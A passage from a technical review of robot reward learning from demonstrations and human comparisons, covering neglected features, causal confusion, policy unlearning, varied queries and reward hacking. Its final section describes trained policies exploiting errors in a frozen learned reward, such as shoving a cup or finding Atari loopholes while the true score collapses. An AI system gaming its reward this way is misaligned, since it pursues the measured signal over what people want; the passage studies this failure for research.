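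Suppose the learner is also unsure how much the cup may tilt, and considers two equally likely possibilities, one giving a particular answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. A comparison about tilt then offers 0.28 bits. The learner will ask about tilt first, and will continue until the answers favouring one possibility outnumber those favouring the other by four, which takes about seven questions on average. Each further uncertainty of this kind adds about seven more. With the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues and a penalty of just 0.05 bits per question, the learner would stop after settling the tilt, without ever asking about the person.

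DemPref chooses its questions using a finite set of samples from the belief, so it can miss the mistake completely. If the belief assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to the region containing the true reward, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 samples falls there. All the sampled rewards may then imply the same answer to the question that would reveal the mistake, which would make that question's estimated gain close to zero.

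If the demonstrations leave a reward with a probability of exactly zero, no comparison can raise it, because each update multiplies the existing probability. DemPref avoids this for every reward it can express, but other learners may not, for instance if they discard every reward under which the demonstration isn't optimal. Comparisons also can't recover the true reward if it depends on a missing feature. If distance from the person matters but isn't among the features, no setting of the weights can represent the true reward, and the comparisons can only adjust the other weights to approximate it.

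### More demonstrations from the same teacher

Collecting more demonstrations doesn't always avoid these problems. Bıyık and colleagues also report results with three demonstrations in the three simulated tasks where one had replaced 10 to 25 answers. Three worked better than one on the lunar lander. In the driving task, the extra demonstrations helped only during the first ten or so comparisons. With the Fetch arm, they slowed learning, although three were still better than none.

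The paper's explanation is that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief further from the true reward. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary demonstration quality separately, and the demonstrations came from a planner instead of a person. DemPref's shortened formula may also have contributed, since three demonstrations triple the effect of the total it leaves out. Bıyık and colleagues recommend a single demonstration, which they found reliable in all three tasks. Dividing the trust constant by three would limit the learner's confidence in much the same way and still let it average out random errors across three demonstrations.

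Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove a systematic error in them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one but not identical to it. More demonstrations make the learner more certain of that nearby reward. In a new setting, the learned reward does about as well as the demonstrator would have done there. A demonstrator who is only noisier than the model assumes causes less trouble, because the extra noise multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of runs unchanged.

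A teacher who neglects one feature is in the more troublesome group. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe such a teacher by giving each feature its own level of care $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Only the products $\beta_i w_i$ affect the demonstrations. If the teacher ignores the distance to the person while demonstrating, $\beta_{\text{person}}$ is zero, and the demonstrations look the same whether the true weight on that distance is large or small. A learner that assumes the teacher attends equally to every feature will infer that the teacher is indifferent to this distance, and will become more confident of it with each new demonstration.

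### Detecting what the teacher neglected

Merker and colleagues find neglected features by measuring how much each one varies. A teacher who is careful around the laptop keeps a similar distance from it every time, while distances the teacher isn't thinking about vary widely. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so the program first simulates demonstrators for every possible combination of features they could care about. This gives two reference distributions for each feature's variance, one from demonstrators who attended to the feature and one from those who didn't. The program then compares the real variances with these distributions and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

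Features that don't matter, such as distance from the apple, also vary widely. Given a description of the task, a language model removes these before the program checks the variances. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it fits the reward, it relies on the old demonstrations for the features the teacher originally attended to, and on the new ones for the feature it named.

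In simulation, this recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about randomly chosen features. The simulated teachers completely ignored one or two features, which made the neglected features as easy as possible to tell from the others. Neglect also didn't always do harm, since teachers who attended to the other three features sometimes kept the cup at a good height by accident.

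Twelve people then guided a physical Franka arm by hand. They gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its own best attempt first, or named the neglected feature. On a scale where 1 is the whole range of the test runs, true reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant.

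However, in that analysis only the demonstrations from the first condition had the special weights. When all three conditions had them, the differences were no longer significant. Without them, even the demonstrations that focused on the named feature lowered the reward, by 0.017. So the benefit seems to come mostly from knowing which demonstrations to trust about which feature, and there is little evidence that people demonstrated the neglected feature better. The request was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed a comfortable working distance and others moved as far away as they could.

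Variance can't reveal an error that the teacher makes the same way every time. If the teacher always passes the person at the same uncomfortably short distance, the variance is low, and the program will treat this feature as well taught. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence of such errors in risky situations, where people act consistently cautiously or consistently boldly even when those actions aren't the best ones. People who want a car to drive less aggressively than they do may be another example, if their own driving is consistent.

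### Correcting only part of the belief

The second study by Merker and colleagues uses the same diagnosis but uses comparisons instead of extra demonstrations. It first summarises DemPref's belief about the weights after the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution, then treats three groups of features differently.

| Features | Centre of the belief | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Where the demonstrations put it | Unchanged |
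| Neglected | Zero | None, so any value is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Set by a language model's confidence |

For the irrelevant features, a language model votes ten times on whether each one matters. If all ten votes are no, the belief constrains that feature's weight to zero about as tightly as it constrains a typical well-taught weight to its value. If the vote is split, the constraint is looser.

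Making the belief flat on the neglected features also changes which questions the learner asks. In the earlier example, once the laptop and person rewards are equally likely, the information gain from the comparison about the person rises from 0.012 bits to 0.28, the same as for the one about tilt. A learner that chooses questions by information gain will now select it without special instruction.

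Merker and colleagues tested this on the coffee task and on a similar task in which an arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of the four relevant features, which gave 20 configurations in all. On average, the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

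In one control, summarising the belief as a bell curve without otherwise changing it made the results slightly worse, so the gain comes from changing the belief, not from simplifying it. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave part of the benefit. Another version kept the mistaken belief but chose questions about the neglected features. It also learned more slowly than the full method, because it still started with strong evidence for the wrong answer.

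The robot can also tell the person what to look at, for example by saying it is unsure about distance to the laptop. In simulation this had mixed results. With one neglected feature, reward rose quickly at first, then declined as the comparisons continued. The simulated person judged only the named feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others, and its weight grew relative to theirs. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the uncertainty shrinks, but have not tested this.

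In a user study of the coffee task, twelve people answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions: with the corrected belief, with the explanation, with both, and with neither. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly. They helped about equally when used separately, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, although participants didn't significantly prefer them. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

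The study tests only part of the sequence. A program generated the flawed demonstrations, and the learner was given the correct list of neglected features instead of having to detect them. The researchers also told participants all four goals and repeated them before each condition, so a person who had forgotten about the laptop might answer less reliably than they did. Participants watched simulated runs because having a real arm carry out arbitrary motions would be unsafe. Merker and colleagues point out that a safety filter would not solve this, because participants would then see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models trained on such data tend to score bad behaviour too highly.

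If the program wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good evidence. This sometimes happened with height above the table in the coffee task, where the learner's reward started lower and recovered only as comparisons replaced the lost information. If the program misses a neglected feature, the original error stays in the belief. The worst mistake is probably the language model calling a relevant feature irrelevant, since the belief then keeps that feature's weight near zero with more confidence than the demonstrations justified. The method doesn't revise its diagnosis as it receives answers to the comparisons.

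Merker and colleagues also did all the learning in simulation and then ran the learned behaviour on a physical arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the simulated teacher had neglected the cat, the knife still came much closer to it under the standard method, after ten comparisons, than under the corrected belief. The same happened with the stove, so in neither case had ten ordinary comparisons restored the clearance that the demonstrations lacked.

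When the teacher had neglected the direction of the blade, however, every method did about equally well, including one that chose its comparisons at random. The stored runs contained many different blade directions, so informative comparisons were common. Few runs stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that taught the robot to balance the two were harder to find.

### Features that always vary together

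Some errors survive any number of comparisons. If the person always sits directly behind the laptop, comparisons can no more separate the two distances than demonstrations could. For two runs in which both distances differ by $\Delta$, the difference in return is

$$w_{\text{laptop}}\,\Delta + w_{\text{person}}\,\Delta = (w_{\text{laptop}} + w_{\text{person}})\,\Delta.$$

The answers can determine the sum of the two weights, but not how it is divided between them. For example, weights of 1 and 0 predict the same answers as weights of 0 and 1. For any given sum, the comparisons therefore leave the belief about the division exactly as it was after the demonstrations. If that belief is wrong, the error has no effect until someone moves the chair.

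If the two distances differ even slightly, comparisons can in principle correct the error, but this can take a very long time. If the two rewards predict the favourable answer with probabilities of 0.535 and 0.465 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, overcoming odds of 100 to 1 takes about 480 comparisons instead of six. A policy that stays close to the demonstrations will tend to produce runs with such slight differences, because it passes the same objects in the same arrangement.

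Researchers call the resulting mistake causal confusion, in which the learner attributes a preference to something that merely accompanied its real cause. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of the problem. Earlier work had mostly examined it in behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning, with only anecdotal reports from preference learning. Tien, He and colleagues found that irrelevant features, errors in the answers and missing information about the state could all make the learned reward worse. In a workshop version, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien (2022) reported that larger reward models were also more vulnerable. A larger network can represent the true reward more easily, but it can also represent more of the false rewards that fit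 the same answers.

Choosing comparisons more carefully can help if some of the available runs separate the features. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, select comparisons from a fixed dataset using the reward model's uncertainty and the transitivity of preferences (if a person prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C). But no selection rule can select a run with the person away from the laptop if the dataset doesn't contain one.

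### Asking people for their reasons

A person who prefers one run to another often knows why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, collect this reason as a short sentence along with the preference. In their example, a robot should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red during training, the reward model can predict every preference from colour alone. The reason "because the box is larger" indicates that the preference depends on size.

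Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a run by a list of numbers $\phi(\xi)$ and uses a fixed language model to turn the reason into another list, $\psi$. It then splits the run's numbers into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Each part contributes to the reward, but training applies the Bradley-Terry model only to the first part, so that part has to account for the person's choice. The stricter of two versions adds a loss term that pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both runs, so that it can't account for the choice. A further term keeps the first part from making up the whole reward, because the remainder may hold other useful information about the task.

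Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks in which an arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model gave the higher reward to the correct run. The table shows the results from camera images, in per cent.

| Task | Comparisons from one task | Comparisons from all four tasks | All four tasks with reasons |
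|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 17 | 53 | 96 |
| Push | 61 | 87 | 100 |
| Place | 46 | 83 | 100 |
| Pull | 5 | 59 | 98 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models that scored 17% and 5% had learned to follow colour. The same models had scored 83% and 100% before the swap, so testing only on familiar scenes would have left most of the problem hidden. Reasons helped less when the reward model received the positions of objects instead of images, and in that version they slightly worsened performance on the pulling task.

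When people gave no reasons for their answers, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task brought little improvement. With reasons, accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap rose from 82% at 1,000 comparisons to 91% at 2,000. People may not have to explain every answer, since accuracy was 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, against 60% with none.

Programs generated all the answers and reasons, and every reason named the true cause. Real people may give vague or mistaken reasons. The training tasks also helped the method more than the red-box example suggests. Colours differed between tasks while the reason stayed the same, so colour could not explain all the answers. The reason enters training as a fixed list of numbers, and the network has to learn which visible property belongs to it. If the larger cube had always been red, the network could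 have matched redness to "larger" and still fitted all the training data. Similarly, in the coffee task, "because it stays away from the person" might be of little use if the person sat behind the laptop in every scene.

A reason is easier to use when the features are named. DemPref already has a separate weight for the person, so a program could apply the answer to that weight alone. Merker and colleagues do something similar when the robot names the feature before the person answers.

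Language can also help before the comparisons begin. *Masked IRL* (Minyoung Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". (This is not the Hwang who led the work on reasons.) A language model selects the parts of the recorded state that matter for the instruction. During training, the program adds random noise to each of the other parts in turn and penalises the reward model if its output changes. The noise creates combinations that never occurred in the demonstrations, such as the person moving while the laptop stays still. In simulation and on a real arm, the method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

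The noise is easy to add when the state lists each object's position separately, but moving a person convincingly within an image is much harder. With camera images, someone can move the real chair between rounds instead. Once the person and the laptop are far apart, a single pair of runs can separate the two distances, and the estimate of about six comparisons becomes realistic again.

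## What can go wrong in the first rounds of comparisons

An estimate of six comparisons assumes that the robot can still carry the cup once training on the reward begins, and that its runs differ enough for the teacher's answers to be informative. Either assumption can fail in the first few rounds. Reinforcement learning may destroy the imitated skill before the reward is accurate enough to be useful, or the imitated policy may deliver the cup in nearly the same way every time, leaving the teacher little to choose between.

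### How a competent policy gets worse

Reinforcement learning for robots usually trains two networks. One is the policy. The other, the critic, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. If the policy outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(s)$, training moves its weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big].$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate, which indicates how to change the action to get a higher return. Behavioural cloning produces a policy but no critic, so at first this slope comes from random weights.

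Suppose the cloned arm moves sideways at the correct speed of 0.3 as it nears the seated person, where the demonstrated speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1. A random critic's output might rise with speed at a slope of 2. With a step size of 0.01, each update adds 0.02 to the speed, so ten updates take it to 0.5, two standard deviations too fast. The errors don't cancel between neighbouring states, because a network's output changes smoothly and nearby states get similar slopes. The arm therefore drifts off the demonstrated path, where the cloned policy was already weak, and its runs begin to fail. The critic eventually learns from these failures and the policy recovers, but by then the robot has spent much of its practice relearning what it could do at the start.

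A better critic can't make up for an untrained reward model. Even a perfect critic would only estimate returns under a random reward, and the policy would get steadily better at earning that reward. So the reward model should first be trained on some human comparisons, then the critic should be fitted to the new reward, and only then should the policy change. Ibarz and colleagues roughly followed this order in Atari, running the second pretraining after collecting the first labels. Each later round changes the reward again, which leaves the critic partly out of date.

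The damage can be large even when the original policy is nearly perfect. Scherer and colleagues measured the damage as the area between a method's success rate and a 100% success rate over 500,000 steps of practice, in units of 100,000 steps. A robot that always succeeds scores 0, and one that never succeeds scores 5. The table gives medians for four of their six simulated tasks.

| Method | Square | Coffee | Threading | Hammer Cleanup |
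|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 without practice | 0.80 | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.10 |
| Coherent reward | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| ResFit | 0.64 | 0.17 | 4.90 | 0.04 |
| Policy Decorator | 1.31 | 3.27 | 3.67 | 1.32 |
| PLD | 1.48 | 2.75 | 4.96 | 1.19 |
| Control without the coherent reward | 1.79 | 3.12 | 4.83 | 3.54 |

On Hammer Cleanup, pi-0.5 already succeeded 98% of the time. The control's score of 3.54 equals failing every attempt for 354,000 of the 500,000 steps. PLD needed about 300,000 steps to get back to the original success rate, although Scherer and colleagues had to write their own version of it and included only its reinforcement learning part. All these methods except the coherent reward learned from a signal that the simulator supplied. A reward model fitted to the first few dozen human answers would be less reliable than that signal, so unlearning could be worse with comparisons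 than it was in these experiments.

### Starting the reward from a constant

*Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) examines what a reward model outputs before it has any labels. Standard methods of initialising a network spread its weights evenly, but the resulting rewards are patchy, with high values in arbitrary places. Learning went much better when a high patch happened to lie near the goal. The patches also bias the first runs, which makes many of the early pairs look almost the same.

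Their remedy is to make the reward constant before anyone answers a question. The agent first explores without a task, for 15 episodes in their tests. The program then trains the reward model to output the same number $c$ in every state $s$ that the agent visited on any run $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{s\in\tau}\big|\hat r(s)-c\big|.$$

This takes no human time and very little computing. Verma and Kambhampati tested it on grid worlds of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, in which an agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. A program answered the comparisons according to distance from the goal. On the smaller grid, the constant start led to higher average returns over three training runs than four other initialisations, and to less variation than all but one of them, which set every weight in the network to zero. Setting the weights to zero also makes the reward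 constant, but it performed poorly, probably because a network of zeros passes no gradient back to its inner layers. On the larger grid, the constant start beat the one standard initialisation they tried.

Starting with a constant reward might suit a cloned policy well, although the experiments involved neither imitation nor a robot. Under a constant reward, all runs of the same length have the same return, so the reward does not favor departing from the demonstrations until answers arrive. If runs end when the cup is delivered, a positive constant would encourage the arm to delay, so zero would be safer. The method also leaves the critic randomly initialized, and the first few answers may make the reward patchy again in places that nobody has judged.

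### What the remedies cost

Training the critic before the policy changes can protect the policy. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid movement, reports that a random critic can quickly erode the style of movement learned in earlier training. Its method takes the critic from an earlier training stage and trains it for 5,000 iterations while the policy stays fixed, then trains the policy with a small learning rate. On a physical arm, training the critic this way needs runs of the unchanged policy, but the two-stage loop already has to produce those for the comparisons.

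Training the critic on the demonstrations alone seems to help much less. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared a pretrained critic with a random one on six simulated manipulation tasks, starting from the same imitated policy. Pretraining brought little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. They attribute this to the pretrained critic estimating returns for the imitated policy, while fine-tuning requires estimates for the better policy it is working towards. Critics for these two policies ranked actions differently even when the imitated policy succeeded almost every time. A single policy also takes nearly the same action whenever it reaches a given state, so a critic trained on its runs learns how good each state is but little about how the possible actions differ.

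Other results are similar. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pretrained on 64 tasks started well ahead of a randomly initialized one on new scenes and objects, but the random one caught up within one iteration and then overtook it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that pretraining the critic as well as the policy helped in some environments but not all. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) leaves the critic out of pretraining, then briefly trains a new one on the recorded data just before practice begins.

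These results conflict with *HuMBLE* less than they appear to, because the algorithm that Dong and colleagues used never trains the imitated policy on the critic's estimates. It samples several actions from that policy, adds a small learned correction to each, and takes the original or corrected action with the highest estimated value. This limits the harm a bad estimate can do. *HuMBLE* trains the policy directly on the critic's estimates, so errors change the policy's weights and a warm-up matters more.

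If the imitated policy is frozen and the robot learns a correction on top of it, an engineer can restore the original policy by removing the correction. Freezing alone doesn't prevent the combined policy from losing what the robot learned from imitation. ResFit, Policy Decorator and PLD all froze pi-0.5, yet ResFit's success rate dropped early on four of the six tasks and PLD's dropped on all six. Policy Decorator's success rate on Hammer Cleanup at times fell from nearly perfect to about 10% within 50,000 steps. A tight limit on the correction reduces this risk but also restricts what the robot can learn. For example, if a wider path around the person requires speeds that differ from the imitated ones by 0.3, a correction limited to 0.1 cannot produce it.

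A penalty on distance from the imitated policy restricts learning more gradually. For two bell-shaped action distributions of equal width, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{k^2}{2},$$

where $k$ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Moving one standard deviation costs $0.5\alpha$ per step and moving three costs $4.5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the penalty. Small corrections are cheap, but the wide path is worth taking only if it gains more than $4.5\alpha$ per step. The penalty can't distinguish a random critic's error from a change that the teacher asked for, so a weight that protects the policy in round one may hold it back in round five. According to Scherer and colleagues, DICE-RL avoids early losses with a penalty that it adjusts to the estimated returns.

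Keeping the imitation loss, as in the Atari experiments, requires only the stored recordings, while the penalty requires the cloned policy's action probabilities. Unlike the loss, the penalty also applies in states that the demonstrations don't cover, where the cloned policy is unreliable. Weakening either one as the teacher answers more comparisons is a compromise, but phasing out the imitation loss gave mixed results in Atari. The coherent reward mostly avoids unlearning, but it needs an added correction before it can use the teacher's answers.

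### When the runs look alike

Any remedy that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations also keeps its runs close to each other. Suppose the learner considers two equally likely rewards. One adds a point for every 10 centimetres of distance from the person, and the other subtracts a point. The robot shows two runs that pass the person at 40 and 42 centimetres. Their returns differ by 0.2, so the rewards give the teacher a 55% and a 45% chance of picking the wider run. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and 0.993 bits would remain even if it knew the true reward. The answer therefore gives the learner

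$$1 - 0.993 \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}$$

about the reward. If the runs pass at 40 and 62 centimetres instead, the returns differ by 2.2 and the chances are 90% and 10%. The answer is then worth $1 - 0.469 \approx 0.53$ bits, about 73 times as much. At three to five seconds each, 73 answers about nearly identical runs would take four to six minutes. When the difference in return is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the information.

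People find it hard to compare two runs that are about equally good. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, asked people to judge pairs of simulated runs and found that the answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this gets worse with a common way of choosing questions, which is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If each model estimates returns with errors of about the same size, the predictions differ most when the two returns are nearly equal, because the logistic curve that turns a difference in return into a predicted preference is steepest there. Choosing questions by information gain is less prone to this problem.

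Ibarz and colleagues seem to claim the opposite, that imitation widens coverage because random exploration rarely reaches anything worth judging. Both claims can hold, depending on how often the policy succeeds and what the learner still needs to know. If the arm delivers the cup with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one of two independent runs succeeds is $2p(1-p)$. For an untrained arm that succeeds 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs contain one delivery and one failure. At 50% success, half of the pairs do, and at 95%, about 10% do. Imitation therefore helps a great deal when it turns a policy that almost always fails into a mediocre one, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but a very good imitated policy again produces few pairs from which the learner can tell why delivery matters.

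For comparisons about how to deliver the cup, an untrained arm's runs provide no useful information about clearance, and an imitated arm passes the person only at the distances it learned. If the demonstrator took a wide path one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten demonstrations contain no wide path, and a policy that copies the recorded frequencies will then never take one. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves more generally that cloning can be as accurate as possible on average and still sometimes give no probability to actions the demonstrator would have taken. A method that improves the policy only from its own runs then can't discover those actions, and a teacher who watches only those runs can't choose them.

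### Getting more varied runs

Random noise is the simplest way to vary the runs, but independent noise at each step partly cancels. If the policy doesn't steer back, independent sideways errors of 2 millimetres per step shift the path by about 14 millimetres over 50 steps, while repeating the same 2-millimetre error in one direction at every step shifts it by 100 millimetres, which is much easier for a teacher to see. Too much noise also makes a skilled policy less accurate. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* shows that a policy that mixes in uniformly random actions and stays as accurate as plain cloning can guarantee only a little coverage, and less as the number of possible actions grows.

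Training several policies on the same demonstrations gives more natural variation. Dong and colleagues found that one policy's actions clustered tightly, while those of three policies trained on identical data spread much more widely. Training a critic on the pooled runs raised performance after fine-tuning to an average of 1.26 times that of ordinary critic pretraining. When they kept the total number of runs fixed, performance generally rose with the number of extra policies, and five worked best. They did not show the runs to people, but the same runs could supply the first comparisons. This approach requires extra training and, on a physical arm, time to run each policy.

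Saved versions of the policy from earlier in training are an even easier source of varied runs, and some of those runs will fail in ways that are useful to compare. Moving the chair or the cup between questions also adds variety, as long as both runs in a pair start from the same arrangement.

Mu and colleagues have their robot learn a set of distinct skills, without any reward, before the first comparison. Their method then favours pairs of runs from skills with different estimated returns, and also takes account of the reward model's uncertainty. It beat earlier methods in most cases on seven simulated tasks, where a program judged the pairs and answered at random when two runs were nearly equal. *SENIOR* (2025) instead picks pairs in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions. Such pairs are easier to judge, but the difference may have nothing to do with the open question.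 For example, two coffee runs could differ greatly in elbow position but pass the person at the same distance.

The most informative run may be too dangerous to try on a real arm. If a safety filter keeps the arm at least 30 centimetres from people, nobody can reject a run that passes at 5 centimetres, because no such run is ever shown. Merker and colleagues used simulated runs to avoid this problem. These can show a near-collision without danger, though they may be less convincing about whether the coffee spills.

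Large collections of robot data mostly leave out failures, and this filtering also affects the reward models trained on them. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such models with human judgements of real robot runs. The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tool-use tasks. In one of their own recordings, a robot was told to lift a lid without touching a bowl, and all three models gave rising rewards as the lid knocked into the bowl. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of bad examples. A further test supports their explanation, because one model's rankings moved closer to people's when it was given videos of real failures along with its instructions. Part of the decline could also be because harder tasks have details that are harder to see.

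### Comparisons about states the robot no longer visits

Old runs and deliberately bad ones add variety, but they may show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that asking about such behaviour wastes much of the teacher's effort. An answer about states the robot never reaches can improve the reward model overall without helping the next policy update.

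A simple bound shows why. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let $\delta$ be the critic's average error over the same states and actions, measured against the learned reward. The critic's error in estimating the true return is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \delta.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 over the states the current policy visits can change its estimated return by up to 1. This bound applies only to the current policy and doesn't include errors in states it doesn't visit. An update can take the robot into states where the errors are larger.

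Hu and colleagues first tested the idea on a task in which a point had to cross a square to reach a goal, with eight comparisons of five-step clips. Choosing clips at random from all past experience, or by disagreement between reward models, mostly produced clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing clips from recent runs led to faster learning. Their full method, QPA, picks clips at random from the latest runs, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the critic's training data from those runs and cuts each compared clip into many shorter ones to get more training examples. The table compares QPA with two earlier methods, PEBBLE and SURF, which choose clips by disagreement. The last two rows are success rates in per cent, and the others are returns.

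| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

The advantage is clearest for walking and running. On the drawer task, results varied by about 40 points between the five training runs, so a difference of 7 points means little. QPA makes three changes at once, but when Hu and colleagues added only the choice of recent runs to PEBBLE, learning still improved considerably on the three locomotion tasks they tried. When they let QPA take 20% or 50% of its questions from all stored runs, performance on the locomotion tasks declined. In all these experiments, a program answered the questions in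 place of a person.

This evidence doesn't settle how to choose runs from an imitated policy, because QPA's robots did not start from demonstrations and their learning algorithm encouraged varied actions. When Hu and colleagues removed that encouragement, performance suffered. Recent runs of a cloned coffee arm would be relevant but might all pass the person at nearly the same distance. It is probably better to ask the teacher about runs made with small, sustained changes to the current policy than about its unaltered runs or a large store of old ones, because the changed runs show alternatives that the next update could reach.

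On a physical robot, an engineer may want feedback about safety before it is relevant to the current policy. Hu and colleagues illustrate a wasted question with a robot that is still learning to grasp blocks while its overseer gives feedback about not harming people. That feedback doesn't help with grasping, but if the engineer waits to collect it until the policy reaches dangerous states, the arm will already be moving towards someone.

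## Whether the robot exploits the reward once it leaves the demonstrations

As the policy improves, the robot starts to do things that nobody has demonstrated or compared. The learned reward still gives these things a score, which may be far too high. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the learned reward but does worse at what people want. The robot is still getting better at earning its reward, so reward hacking, unlike unlearning, doesn't mean that training has broken down.

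Several robot systems from 2025 and 2026 keep their reward model fixed while the policy trains, with large reported gains in success. Evidence from Atari suggests that keeping the reward model fixed is risky, and a robot experiment from October 2026 shows that a rising success rate can hide the resulting damage.

### How training finds the errors

Demonstrations and early comparisons constrain a reward model's scores only for behaviour similar to the runs they contain. The scores for other behaviour depend on how the network extrapolates. In the coffee task, the reward model might have learned to score a run higher the sooner the cup reaches the far side. No demonstrator spilled any coffee, so nothing in the data lowers the score for a spill.

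| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the cup along the demonstrated path | 7 | 7 |
| Delivers it with more room for the person | 9 | 8 |
| Leaves the cup where it is | 0 | 1 |
| Shoves the cup across the desk and spills the coffee | −5 | 10 |

Training selects the shove because it has the highest learned reward, even though it has the lowest true reward. A test on runs of the imitated policy would not reveal this error, because that policy never shoves the cup and the model ranks the first three behaviours correctly.

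This can happen even if the errors are unbiased. Suppose the robot can choose among ten equally good behaviours, and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of one point. The behaviour with the highest learned reward is then overrated by about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 behaviours, the figure rises to about 3.2 points, because a more thorough search finds larger errors in the same reward model.

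*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which a vision-language model was the only source of reward. On the Assemble-Nut task, the model often signalled success before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never learned to complete the task.

### A finished reward model in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues normally kept collecting labels while the agent trained. To test training without new labels, they froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This should have made learning easier, since the new agent had a finished reward model from the start.

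The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on in these three games, the reward model predicted higher and higher returns while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the learned reward. When labelling continues, an annotator can mark such behaviour down as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, although scores also sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training, especially when the labels contained errors.

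In the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model had only comparisons collected before training. Here it had the full 6,800 labels, collected throughout another agent's training, and that still wasn't enough. Those labels covered the situations the first agent got into, but the new agent presumably reached some that nobody had judged. A reward model that has produced one good policy may therefore be unsafe for training the next, which matters for robots because the point of a general reward model is to reuse it.

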